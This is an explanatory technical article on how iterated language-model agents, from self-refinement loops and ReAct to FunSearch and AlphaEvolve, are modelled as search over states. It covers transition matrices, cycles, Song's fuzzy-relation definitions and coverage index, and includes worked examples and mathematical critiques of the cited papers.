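# Iterated AI agents: how feeding a model's outputs back as inputs is modelled as search

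## Background: what it means to feed a model's output back to it

An iterated AI agent is software that repeatedly feeds a language model's output back to it as input. Programmers use such loops to polish drafts, to let a model look things up and act on the results, and to search for better computer programs. Each round starts from what an earlier round produced, so a run moves through the space of possible texts or programs, which is why much of the theory treats it as a search. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during the run, whereas retraining a model on its own outputs changes them.

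### A loop run for three rounds

In the simplest case a model rewrites a sentence and then rewrites its own rewrite. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, gave several models a fixed instruction to rephrase a sentence, then fed each answer back with the same instruction and nothing else. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, went like this:

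| Round | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | We begin with a prologue. |
| 1 | The story commences with a prologue. |
| 2 | The narrative begins with a prologue. |
| 3 | The story commences with a prologue. |

Round 3 repeated round 1, and the model kept alternating between the two wordings for the rest of the example's six rounds. The original's "we" disappeared in the first round and never came back. By the second round, the input contained no sign that it had been there.

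The *state* of a loop is everything the loop carries from one round to the next, which here is a single sentence. The *operator* is the fixed procedure that turns one state into the next. Geng and colleagues define it by the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the model selects words. Changing any of these gives a different operator. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, kept the "we" as it went from "We begin" to "We start" and back again.

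The *context-update rule* determines how the last output becomes the next input. In the rewriting loop, the new sentence replaces the old one. The *stopping rule* is a set number of rounds, which was 50 in the main experiments. Many loops also have an *evaluator*, a test, score or second model that assesses an output before the loop keeps it or feeds it back. The rewriting loop has no evaluator, so it feeds back every output.

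### The same parts in larger systems

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced self-refinement, using one model with separate prompts to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. The model is therefore its own evaluator. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the revised program uses the formula. The loop stops when the feedback contains a stop signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments.

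Madaan and colleagues give two versions of their context-update rule. The simple version passes on the task, the latest draft and the feedback on that draft. The version they ran also includes all the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model's input contains its past mistakes. The state is therefore the whole history, whereas in the rewriting loop it was a single sentence.

Tool-using agents can work in a similar way. In *ReAct*, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced a few months earlier, a model produces thoughts (free text that changes nothing in the outside world) and actions, such as a Wikipedia search. It gets back observations, such as the text the search returned. The software appends all of these to a transcript, which is the state. The operator now includes Wikipedia as well as the model. The loop doesn't score intermediate steps. It ends when the model issues a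 "finish" action with its answer or reaches the step limit, which was seven in the question-answering experiments.

Yao and colleagues found one frequent failure in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. The transcript grew each time, so the state never repeated, even though the behaviour did. Whether a run counts as a loop therefore depends on what the state includes. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, makes such choices explicit using Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. For ordinary reasoning tasks, Li defines the state as the problem statement plus all the thoughts so far, and the action as the next thought. The transition to the next state is concatenation, which is the same as the appending rule. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer serves as the evaluator.

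The evaluator matters far more in program search. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system whose state is a database of programs and their scores. Each round draws two programs from the database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt from which the model writes a new version. Separate code then runs and scores the new program, discarding it if it runs out of time or memory or produces invalid output. The user can stop at any point and take the best program found. With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch produced a program that builds a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which was larger than any such set known at the time.

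AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It edits whole files of code, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print its control loop in six lines:

1. Sample a parent program from the database, with some others for inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from them.
3. Get proposed edits from the model.
4. Apply the edits to the parent.
5. Run the evaluator on the result.
6. Store the new program with its scores.

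The launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as relatives of hill-climbing. To find a network with as many links as possible and no closed loops of three or four links, for example, hill-climbing starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, and keeps the change if the score goes up. FunSearch applies the same method to programs that generate the network, with a language model making the small changes. AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search for the network. The database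 lets the next round start from an output other than the latest one, which the rewriting loop does not allow.

### How a model picks its words

Llama's chain got stuck on two sentences almost at once, but other rewriting loops keep producing new ones. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes a loop as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text after t rounds and F is the prompt template together with the model. One of Tacheny's loops started from "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." The instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its exact meaning. By round 50, "across cultures and generations" had become "across cultures and time zones", and no sentence in the printed run occurs twice. An evaluator that compared each rewrite with the original might have caught this change in meaning.

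The two loops used different models and prompts, and they also picked words differently. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a separate rule then chooses one. The chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities, so even a single answer is produced by a small loop.

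*Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, but doing so at each step may not produce the most likely sentence. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length equal to that token's probability.

*Temperature*, written T, changes the tokens' probabilities before one is sampled. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token becomes more likely. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. No temperature above zero reduces a token's probability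 to zero, so many experiments also cut off the unlikely ones. The usual method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9.

Greedy decoding makes the operator close to an ordinary function, because the same input gives the same output apart from small variations that hardware can introduce. Llama's run used greedy decoding. Tacheny sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so each sentence had many possible successors. Madaan and colleagues report "greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7", but temperature has no effect on greedy decoding because it never changes which token is most likely. It is unclear whether they used greedy decoding or sampled at 0.7.

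### Three sentences as a graph and a table

Llama's three sentences, labelled B ("We begin"), C ("The story commences") and N ("The narrative begins"), form a *directed graph*, which is a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a state, and an arrow runs from one state to another if the operator can produce the second from the first. Under greedy decoding, the arrows run from B to C, from C to N, and from N to C. Llama's run follows these arrows along the *path* B, C, N, C. No arrow leads back to B, so Llama can never return to its opening sentence.

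Under sampling each arrow also needs a probability. A *transition matrix* is a table of these, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Here is one with made-up numbers, on the assumption that no other sentences exist:

| From | to B | to C | to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| N | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each row sums to 1, because the operator has to output something. To get the chance of going from B to N in two rounds, take each possible stop on the way, multiply the two probabilities, and add up the results: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.60. Multiplying the matrix by itself does this for every pair of states at once:

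| From | to B in two rounds | to C in two rounds | to N in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| N | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Multiplying by the original matrix again gives the matrix for three rounds, and each further multiplication adds a round. Operators with two stages are also modelled by multiplication. For a loop that translates English into another language and back, Geng and colleagues multiply the matrix for the outward translation by the matrix for the return.

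The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current one and that the same table applies in every round. A process with the first property is a *Markov chain*. The rewriting loop has both properties because each call to the model receives only the latest sentence and the same instruction.

A *fixed point* is a state that the operator leaves unchanged, and a *cycle* is a loop of states that repeats. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms for repeated paraphrasing. Llama's greedy run ends in a cycle of length two, alternating between C and N. If the model had returned N when given N, N would have been a fixed point. C and N are also each fixed points if we count two rounds as one step.

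The made-up sampling table has no fixed point and no cycle that the loop must follow, but the loop still tends to follow the cycle. Starting from C, it has a 0.8 probability of leaving in one round and a 0.60 probability of being at C two rounds later.

A model's outputs can nearly repeat without ever matching exactly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase a sentence about the filibuster repeatedly. Round 9 matches round 7 except for one extra word, "simple", while round 8 has a different wording. A strict test for equality would not detect this near-cycle, so they measure how much editing it takes to turn one text into the other.

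The table would be far too large to fill in for every text that a model might write, so researchers have settled for narrower questions. They study which texts a loop can reach and how hard a given target is to reach. They also study whether the loop settles on a single text, settles into a cycle, or never settles. A loop can settle on a bad answer as easily as on a good one, so other researchers study whether the answers improve from round to round, which depends heavily on the evaluator. A system that stores its earlier outputs, as FunSearch does, also needs a rule for choosing which of them the next round should start from.

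## States, transitions and trajectories: defining an iterated agent

We need to define a step before we can ask which texts a loop can reach. *Where to Search* (Song, 2025) gives definitions for any loop in which a language model proposes something, a filter checks it and the result goes back in as input. The definitions use only two sets and a number for each pair of their members, so they don't depend on how the model works inside.

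### Song's definitions

The input set, C1, contains everything the agent can accept, and the output set, C2, contains everything it can produce. Each pair of an input f and an output g has a *membership value*, written μ_f(g), between 0 and 1. Song calls the collection of all these values an *ideal agent*. Mathematically, it is a *fuzzy relation*, which can hold between two things to a degree, whereas an ordinary relation either holds or doesn't.

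The made-up transition table for the three prologue sentences B, C and N is a fuzzy relation whose rows happen to sum to 1, which Song doesn't require. A row could contain 0.9 three times, or all zeros, so a membership value doesn't have to be a probability, although a probability can be used as a membership value.

An agent is *crisp* if all its values are 0 or 1. Song's *safety envelope* is a crisp agent, T0, that sets limits for another agent, T. T stays within the envelope if T(f, g) ≤ T0(f, g) for every pair, which means T must be 0 wherever T0 is 0 and can take any value wherever T0 is 1.

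Suppose the rule is that no rewrite may drop the word "we". Only B ("We begin") contains it, so the envelope looks like this:

| From | to B | to C | to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The envelope restricts transitions rather than states, since C is an acceptable successor to N but not to B. It changes the agent's row for B from 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 to 0.1, 0, 0. This is a valid row of a fuzzy relation, but probabilities must sum to 1 and these sum to 0.1, so a programmer has to decide what happens to a rejected sentence. If the software retries until a sentence passes, the loop stays at B forever. If it stops at the first rejection, the run ends in that round with probability 0.9.

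An *iterated agent* is one for which C2 lies inside C1, so that every possible output is also a valid input. An English-to-French translator doesn't meet this condition unless it also translates the French back into English. A language model that writes plain text easily meets it, because the model accepts any text as input. The condition matters more when inputs need a particular format. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes IdeaSearchFitter, a system that searches for formulas to fit a set of data. One model call writes a short rationale and some rough formulas, and another turns a rough formula into a string that software can parse. The code retries a limited number of times and then rejects any string that still fails to parse, since it would be useless as an input.

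Finally, a *search trajectory* is a finite sequence of states in which every step has a membership value above zero. In the original table, B, C, N, C is a search trajectory of length three. No search trajectory can include a step from C to B, because that step has a membership value of zero. A trajectory may visit a state twice, and it only has to be possible, even if no run has followed it.

Both the trajectory and the envelope are defined one step at a time. This is a weakness in a safety envelope, because a rule permitting only small changes at each step could have allowed all 50 rewrites that gradually altered Tacheny's music sentence. The envelope could compare a rewrite with the original only if the loop kept the original in its state.

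### Agents that take several earlier outputs at once

The symbolic-regression paper contains an earlier version of these definitions. Its operator takes a set of hypotheses and returns a set of new ones, with no degrees of membership. The paper also uses μ, but for how valuable a set of hypotheses is, for example because the formulas are short or make physical sense. The condition for an iterated agent is the same, but Song, Cai and colleagues define the search trajectory only for agents that take one hypothesis at a time.

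That restriction excludes their own system, IdeaSearchFitter, as it normally runs. Its published settings supply two earlier formulas as examples in "fast" mode and five in "expert" mode. Suppose a prompt contains a·x/(1 + x) and log(1 + x), and the model combines them into a·x/(1 + b·log(1 + x)). An arrow from each parent formula to the child would wrongly imply that either parent could have produced it alone. A path through one parent would leave the other out of the history. The actual history is a family tree in which a formula can have several parents, as in FunSearch.

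One fix is to treat the entire collection of formulas as the state. Each round then turns one collection into the next, so there is a single path again. But the path no longer shows which formula came from which, and a collection that only grows can never return to an earlier state.

Song instead sets the number of examples to one for the symbolic-regression experiment in *Where to Search*. This gives each formula a single parent, but it means testing an unusual configuration. Even then, the formula may not be the only information carried from one iteration to the next. IdeaSearchFitter's standard design spreads its requests over several language models and sends more to those whose recent proposals succeeded. The running scores used to choose a model affect the next output but do not appear in a graph of formulas.

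### Which transitions count as possible

If a sequence of texts counts as a search trajectory whenever its probability is above zero, then under a sampling model nearly every sequence counts, including one that goes from "We begin with a prologue" to a soup recipe. A ten-token reply in which each token had a one in 100,000 chance still has a nonzero probability, 10⁻⁵⁰. Top-p sampling and parsers do give some sequences a probability of exactly zero, but then the set of trajectories depends on where the programmer put the cutoff.

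Song uses a threshold, p0, to remove outputs that came from chance variation in sampling. For each input f, Song counts how often f occurred and how often g followed it, and keeps an arrow from f to g only if g's share is greater than p0. Song also excludes inputs that occurred only once, since their only output would have a share of 100%.

Applying thresholds to the made-up table for B, C and N, as if its probabilities were observed shares, gives three different graphs:

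| p0 | Arrows that remain | Can the loop leave C and return? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All seven with a value above zero | Yes |
| 0.5 | B to C, C to N, N to C | Yes |
| 0.75 | C to N | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, we get the same graph as for greedy decoding. At 0.75 the cycle disappears, although the operator hasn't changed. Any claim that a loop rarely revisits its earlier states therefore has to include the threshold used.

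Song's main graph uses a threshold of p0 = 0.1, which removes no outputs for inputs that occurred between two and nine times. Even if an input occurred nine times, an output that followed it once has a share of 0.11 and passes. Song describes the surviving outputs as statistically stable, but some of them could have followed their input only once.

A bigger problem with the term "safety envelope" is that Song derives the envelopes in the experiments from what the models did, so they describe behaviour without constraining it. In the definition, someone fixes the envelope and the agent has to stay inside it. On a grid, the experimental envelope has an arrow for each move that at least one of eight models chose in more than half of its five attempts. In the formula search, the envelope includes only outputs whose share exceeds the frequency threshold p0. Some of the formula system's own outputs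 therefore fall outside its envelope, because their share is above zero but no higher than p0. If the observed share is the membership value, Song's inequality fails for these outputs.

The system's code discards formulas that don't parse or that produce invalid numbers, and it can also discard those with the wrong physical units. These constraints would be a safety envelope in the original sense, although they depend only on the new formula and not on the one before it.

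By December 2025 Song had moved from membership values to probabilities. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe each round as a random transition with probability P(g|f), which they estimate by counting outputs. Their state is all the information that the agent retains, which may include goals, code, files and a summary of past work. They justify the memoryless description by noting that agents often run far beyond what fits in a model's input, so they have to condense their history. The description is fair for agents that do this, but many agents just keep a transcript for as long as it fits.

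### Other meanings of "trajectory"

For agents that keep a transcript, researchers often call the transcript the trajectory. Wen, Dong and Dou (2026) do so in *SmartSearch* for an agent that uses ReAct's format. In one of their examples, an agent looking for an actor searched for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" and got a result about the politician of that name. The bad result stayed in the trajectory, and the agent reasoned from the politician's birth date and answered "Not Found".

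*R²-Searcher* (2026) defines a state as the token sequence accumulated so far in a search, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the current observation and the interaction history as the state. Under these definitions, a trajectory up to round t is the state at round t, whereas for Song it is a path through many states. The two meanings are compatible because deleting the last round of a transcript gives the only state it can have come from, so exactly one path leads from the starting question to each transcript.

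In tree search, "trajectory" can mean either the order in which steps were taken or the branch leading to a node. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, study agents that run machine-learning experiments. Each experiment is a node that records a hypothesis, code, logs, a score and a parent, the experiment whose code it built on. Suppose experiment 2 builds on experiment 1 and fails, and the agent then goes back and builds experiment 3 on experiment 1. The order in time is 1, 2, 3, but the branch leading to experiment 3 is 1, 3. The branch shows how the code developed, but it leaves out part of the history behind the decision to run experiment 3, because the model can read experiment 2's logs before proposing it. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the whole tree as the state when they train a model to make these decisions.

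Tacheny defines a trajectory as a sequence of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Different texts can have almost the same embedding, so a trajectory that returns to nearly the same point may never repeat a sentence. Tacheny does not claim that the embedding space is the loop's true state space. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, uses "trajectory" for the sequence of model outputs, but computes embeddings from three different excerpts: the latest reply, the last three replies, or the last 4,000 characters of the running text. The numbers for the same run can differ slightly depending on the excerpt.

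A further meaning comes from *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs, which model an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. If a file is equally likely to be in any of four folders, the belief is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). After a thorough search of the first folder finds nothing, it becomes (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The trajectory is the sequence of these beliefs. Searching the first folder again would make a transcript of the search longer but leave the belief unchanged.

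Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, apply this framework to agents that search large collections of text. The hidden state is the whole collection, such as a codebase or the web. The actions are tool calls, and each observation is the text that a tool returns. The agent tries to answer a question correctly at low cost. Most such agents, they argue, use the transcript in place of a proper belief:

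s(t+1) = Truncate(s(t) ⊕ {a(t), o(t)})

Here ⊕ means "append", a is the action and o is the observation. Truncate drops the oldest rounds when the text gets too long for the model. Kausik and colleagues replace this update with b(t+1) = Extract(b(t), o(t)), where a separate model call condenses what the agent has found into at most six confirmed facts and open questions. The raw observation is then discarded. b(t) is a belief only in a loose sense, because it contains text and no probabilities.

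Kausik and colleagues tested replacing an agent's usual transcript with condensed notes, using GPT-4o-mini with four agent designs and three sets of questions. On multi-step Wikipedia questions, a ReAct agent scored 29.6% with its usual transcript, 12.2% with no memory and 36.8% with condensed notes in ordinary prose. Prose notes beat the original memory in ten of the twelve combinations of agent design and question set and scored slightly lower in two, although Kausik and colleagues write that the replacement never degrades performance.

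*PABU* (2026) notes that, in principle, some summary of the history would retain everything relevant to the next decision, but nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic environment. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming a model of the environment. Separate software calculates the belief and passes only that to the language model. Its theorems guarantee that the agent's behaviour depends only on the belief, but the guarantee fails if the language model also sees the raw history. Likewise, under any definition of a state, if the operator reads something the state leaves out, the state doesn't determine what can happen next.

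### Whether a state can come back

One run that Kausik and colleagues print shows how much this choice matters. IRCoT, an agent that interleaves reasoning with document searches, had to find a city from an indirect clue about a gold rush. In round 1, it began by restating what it needed to identify. In round 2, it turned to the Black Hills Gold Rush, and in round 3 it began as it had in round 1. It alternated between these two framings, with small changes in wording, until it reached the ten-round limit and answered wrongly.

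Call the two framings X and Y, and suppose for simplicity that they repeat word for word:

| Round | State is the latest text | State is the last two texts | State is the full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X |
| 2 | Y | X Y | X Y |
| 3 | X | Y X | X Y X |
| 4 | Y | X Y | X Y X Y |

If the state is the latest text, the run returns to an earlier state in round 3. If the state is the last two texts, the run does so in round 4. If the state is the full transcript, the run never returns to an earlier state, because the transcript keeps growing, as it did in ReAct's repetitive runs.

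Truncation makes it possible again for a loop to return to an earlier state. Kaplanski studies loops that append each output to the running text but keep only the most recent 12,000 characters. If the replies alternated between two texts of 600 characters each, the window would hold exactly 20 replies, and its contents would be the same after round 22 as after round 20. Any limit on length guarantees that an endless run will eventually repeat a state, because only finitely many texts fit. This guarantee is of no practical use, though, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible states has about 600,000 digits.

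Under greedy decoding with a fixed operator, a loop that returns to an earlier full state will cycle for ever. Returning only to the same latest text doesn't guarantee a cycle. An agent that reads its whole transcript can produce X again and then do something new, because the rest of its input has changed. A graph drawn using only the latest text will show X leading to Y in one round and to a new idea in another, even with no randomness. The graph still records what happened, but its arrows no longer describe a fixed operator.

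Song, Cao and colleagues set a word game in which each prompt contained one earlier word, so the latest word was the state. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up oscillating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE".

The number of cycles found also depends on the rule for deciding whether two states are the same. Song merges formulas only if their strings match exactly, so a·x + b and b + a·x are different states. If an agent goes from one to the other through a third formula, it has completed a cycle algebraically, but Song's graph doesn't show one. Exact matching therefore probably makes cycles look rarer than they are. IdeaSearchFitter's developers already use algebra software to check whether a formula is equivalent to a known answer, so they could probably have merged equivalent formulas too.

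Some states can stall without ever cycling. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, the state includes a list of zeros and ones marking which target passages the agent has found. A query that finds no new target passage leaves the list unchanged. Found passages stay marked, so once the list changes, it can never return to an earlier version.

Near-repetition is a better sign that an agent is stuck than exact repetition. Kausik and colleagues compare the words in successive search queries and count how many of the retrieved passages are new. If the queries stay similar and retrieve little new text for several rounds, their software ends the search and prompts the agent to answer. For IRCoT on questions about code, this cut token use by 39% without lowering accuracy.

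## Measuring how hard a state is to reach by adding up paths

In a graph of states and arrows, a target can be hard to reach because it is many steps away or because few routes lead there. Song combines both in a single number by adding up all the paths from the start to the target, with longer paths counting for less. Network analysts have used such sums since 1953 to measure a person's influence in a social network.

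### The coverage generating function

A path of length n has weight pⁿ times the product of the membership values of its steps, where p is a number between 0 and 1 that Song calls the *continuation parameter*. The *coverage generating function*, written here as P(f, g), is the sum of these weights over all paths from f to g, of any length. If f and g are the same state, the sum includes the path of length zero, which has weight 1.

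In the made-up probability table for the three prologue sentences, the one-step path from B to N contributes 0.3p, the two-step paths together contribute 0.60p², and the three-step paths together contribute 0.495p³. At p = 0.5, these are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.06. The later terms keep shrinking, and the total approaches 0.43.

Nobody has to list the paths one at a time. If M is the table of membership values, then Mⁿ contains the totals for all paths of n steps, so

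P = I + pM + p²M² + p³M³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and accounts for the paths of length zero. Just as the series 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1, the matrix series equals (I − pM)⁻¹, the inverse of I − pM, if p times the *spectral radius* of M is less than 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among M's eigenvalues, and is roughly the factor by which the path totals grow with each extra step.

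In a finite graph with no cycles, no path can visit a state twice, so the series has finitely many terms and always converges. The made-up probability table has a spectral radius of 1, so its series converges for any p below 1. If C and N instead have yes-or-no arrows to themselves and to each other, the number of paths doubles with every step, the spectral radius is 2, and the series converges only for p below 0.5. For those values of p, the total from C to N is p/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.6 this formula gives −3, which can't be a sum of positive terms, so the inverse can exist even when the series diverges.

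Song describes p as a "bookkeeping factor", so P isn't a probability. The loop above reaches N sooner or later with probability 1, even though its total is 0.43. P can also exceed 1, and Song caps it at 1 when using it as the membership value of a whole multi-round search.

If the membership values are transition probabilities and the loop continues after each round with probability p, then P(f, g) is the expected number of times the loop is at g before it stops. Song's model includes neither assumption.

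### The critical parameter and the coverage index

To measure how hard a state is to reach, Song replaces the agent with its safety envelope, in which every permitted step has the value 1. The total is then a weighted count of paths, N₁p + N₂p² + N₃p³ + …, where Nₙ is the number of paths of length n. The *critical parameter* is the smallest p at which this total reaches 1, or 1 if it never does. The *coverage index* is 1 minus the critical parameter, and a higher index is supposed to mean that the state is easier to reach.

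| Routes from f to g | Total | Critical parameter | Coverage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-step paths | 2p² | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Two two-step paths and a direct arrow | p + 2p² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One path of n steps and no others | pⁿ | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, 2p² = 1, so p = 1/√2, or about 0.707. With the direct arrow, the equation becomes p + 2p² = 1, so p = 0.5.

The *shortest distance* from f to g is the smallest number of steps in any path between them. It is 2 in the top row and 1 when there is a direct arrow. When p is small, the shortest paths account for most of the total. The direct arrow contributes 0.01 of a total of 0.0102 at p = 0.01, but half of the total at the critical value of 0.5. Song proves in general that as p approaches 0, the total divided by p to the power of the shortest distance approaches the number of shortest paths. The shortest distance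 is also the minimum number of rounds needed to get from f to g in a search that expands every state found in the previous round.

The index works well for comparing two envelopes with the same start and target. Adding an arrow can only add paths, so it never makes the target look harder to reach. Removing the direct arrow in the table raises the critical parameter from 0.5 to 0.707. Song proposes using such changes to measure how much reach an agent loses under a stricter envelope, and suggests starting with a strict envelope and loosening it once the agent has nearly exhausted what it can reach.

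Comparisons between different targets are much less reliable. If there is a single arrow from f to g and the agent takes it every time, g has a coverage index of 0, the same as a target that no path reaches. The membership values also no longer affect the index, so two paths of two steps each give 0.707 whether the agent follows them in every run or in one run in a million. Adding a thousand arrows from f to dead ends doesn't change the index either, although an agent choosing among them at random would almost never find the target.

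Cycles cause another problem, because the sum also counts paths that reach the target, leave it and return. In Llama's greedy loop, the paths from B to N have lengths 2, 4, 6 and so on, which gives a total of p²/(1 − p²) and a critical parameter of 0.707. An agent with two separate routes gets the same score, but Llama has only one route, and the extra terms come from return visits. If the loop stopped on reaching N, the critical parameter would be 1.

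### Does an intermediate state bound the difficulty?

Song claims that if at least one path from f to g goes through a state h, the critical parameter from f to g is no larger than the larger of the critical parameters from f to h and from h to g. A designer could use this to choose waypoints. If h is easy to reach from f and g is easy to reach from h, both of those parameters are small, so by this bound g must also be easy to reach from f.

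The argument is that joining a path from f to h with a path from h to g always gives a path from f to g, so

P(f, g) ≥ P(f, h) × P(h, g).

Once both factors on the right have reached 1, the left side must have reached 1 as well.

This is correct if no closed walk passes through h. Suppose the only routes are two two-step paths from f to h, and two two-step paths and a direct arrow from h to g. The critical parameter is 0.707 for f to h and 0.5 for h to g. The total for f to g is 2p² × (p + 2p²), which reaches 1 at about 0.609, below 0.707 as expected. The result is still odd, because g scores as easier to reach than h even though every path to g goes through h.

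With a closed walk at h, the claim can fail. Take three arrows: f to h, h to itself, and h to g.

| Journey | Path lengths | Total | Critical parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| f to h | 1, 2, 3, … | p/(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| h to g | 1, 2, 3, … | p/(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| f to g | 2, 3, 4, … | p²/(1 − p) | 0.618 |

The critical parameter is 0.5 for both halves, so it should be at most 0.5 for the whole, but it is 0.618. At p = 0.5, the total is 1 for each half but only 0.5 for the whole. The error comes from counting some paths more than once. The path f, h, h, g can be cut at either visit to h, so the product P(f, h) × P(h, g) includes it twice, while P(f, g) includes it once.

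This counterexample and the correction below do not appear in Song's paper, but both follow directly from its definitions. The correct inequality is

P(f, g) ≥ P(f, h) × P(h, g) / P(h, h),

for any p at which these sums are finite. P(h, h) is 1, for the path of length zero, plus the weighted sum of all closed walks at h.

The inequality follows from cutting each path at its first visit to h. Let F be the total for paths from f that reach h only at their last step. Every path from f to h consists of one of these paths, followed by either nothing or a closed walk at h, so P(f, h) = F × P(h, h). The paths from f to g through h total F × P(h, g), which equals the right-hand side of the inequality. Paths from f to g that avoid h can only add to this total.

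In the example, P(h, h) is 1/(1 − p), or 2 at p = 0.5. The corrected inequality gives a lower bound of 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5 on the total from f to g, which equals the true value. To guarantee that this total reaches the threshold of 1, the product of the totals for the two halves must reach P(h, h) rather than 1. If no closed walk passes through h, P(h, h) is 1 and Song's inequality holds as stated.

The counterexample also works without a state that leads to itself. If we replace the arrow from h to h with a pair of arrows, from h to another state k and back, both halves have a critical parameter of 0.618 and the whole has 0.707. How much the error matters depends on how often agents' graphs contain closed walks. Song assumes that they are rare for agents built on language models and offers two experiments as evidence.

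### The grid experiment

In one experiment, Song had eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, guide an ant to a piece of food on square grids of three sizes. The prompt gave the positions of the ant and the food, allowed a move of one square up, down, left or right, and asked for the ant's next position. Each model answered five times for each square, and its choice counted only if at least three answers agreed. The membership value of a move is the share of the eight models that chose it.

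In the 5×5 graph that Song prints, every arrow reduces the ant's distance to the food, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Closed walks are impossible in this graph because an ant that gets closer to the food at every step can't return to where it started. Song takes this as support for the assumption that closed walks are rare.

However, the prompt tells the model to choose "the position that gets you closer to the target". A model that follows this instruction can't produce a cycle, and the majority vote discards occasional mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that these models can follow a simple instruction on a small grid, but it shows little about what they would do without one.

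Song doesn't calculate critical parameters for the grids, but they are easy to work out if we assume that the envelope contains every move that brings the ant closer. From the corner (0, 0), the results are:

| Grid | Food at | Steps to the food | Number of paths | Critical parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.693 |
| 5×5 | (3, 4) | 7 | 35 | 0.602 |
| 8×8 | (6, 7) | 13 | 1,716 | 0.564 |

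The food gets a better reachability score when the ant is further away, because the number of paths grows quickly enough to outweigh their length. On the 5×5 grid, an ant at (3, 3) is next to the food, and its only permitted move takes it there. Its critical parameter is 1, the worst possible value. The real envelopes may lack some of these moves, which would change the numbers, but any square with a single permitted path to the food would still get the worst score.

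### The formula-search experiment

The other experiment is closer to how people use iterated agents. Song ran IdeaSearchFitter ten times on a benchmark dataset, showing the model one earlier formula at a time, and recorded 34,651 pairs of input formula and resulting output. The frequency threshold p0 determines which arrows stay in the graph and is unrelated to the continuation parameter p.

To find the cycles, Song groups the formulas into *strongly connected components*, sets of states in which each state can reach all the others. At p0 = 0.1, 22 components contain cycles. They hold about 2% of the formulas, and the other 3,299 formulas are outside them. As the threshold rises, the share of formulas in cycles falls quickly towards zero, which Song interprets as a transition from "random guessing" to "stable reasoning".

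Raising the threshold removes arrows from the graph, which can never create a cycle, so the number of formulas in cycles can only fall or stay the same, however the agent behaves. To attribute the fall to reasoning, Song would have to show that the number falls faster than it does when arrows are removed from some comparison graph.

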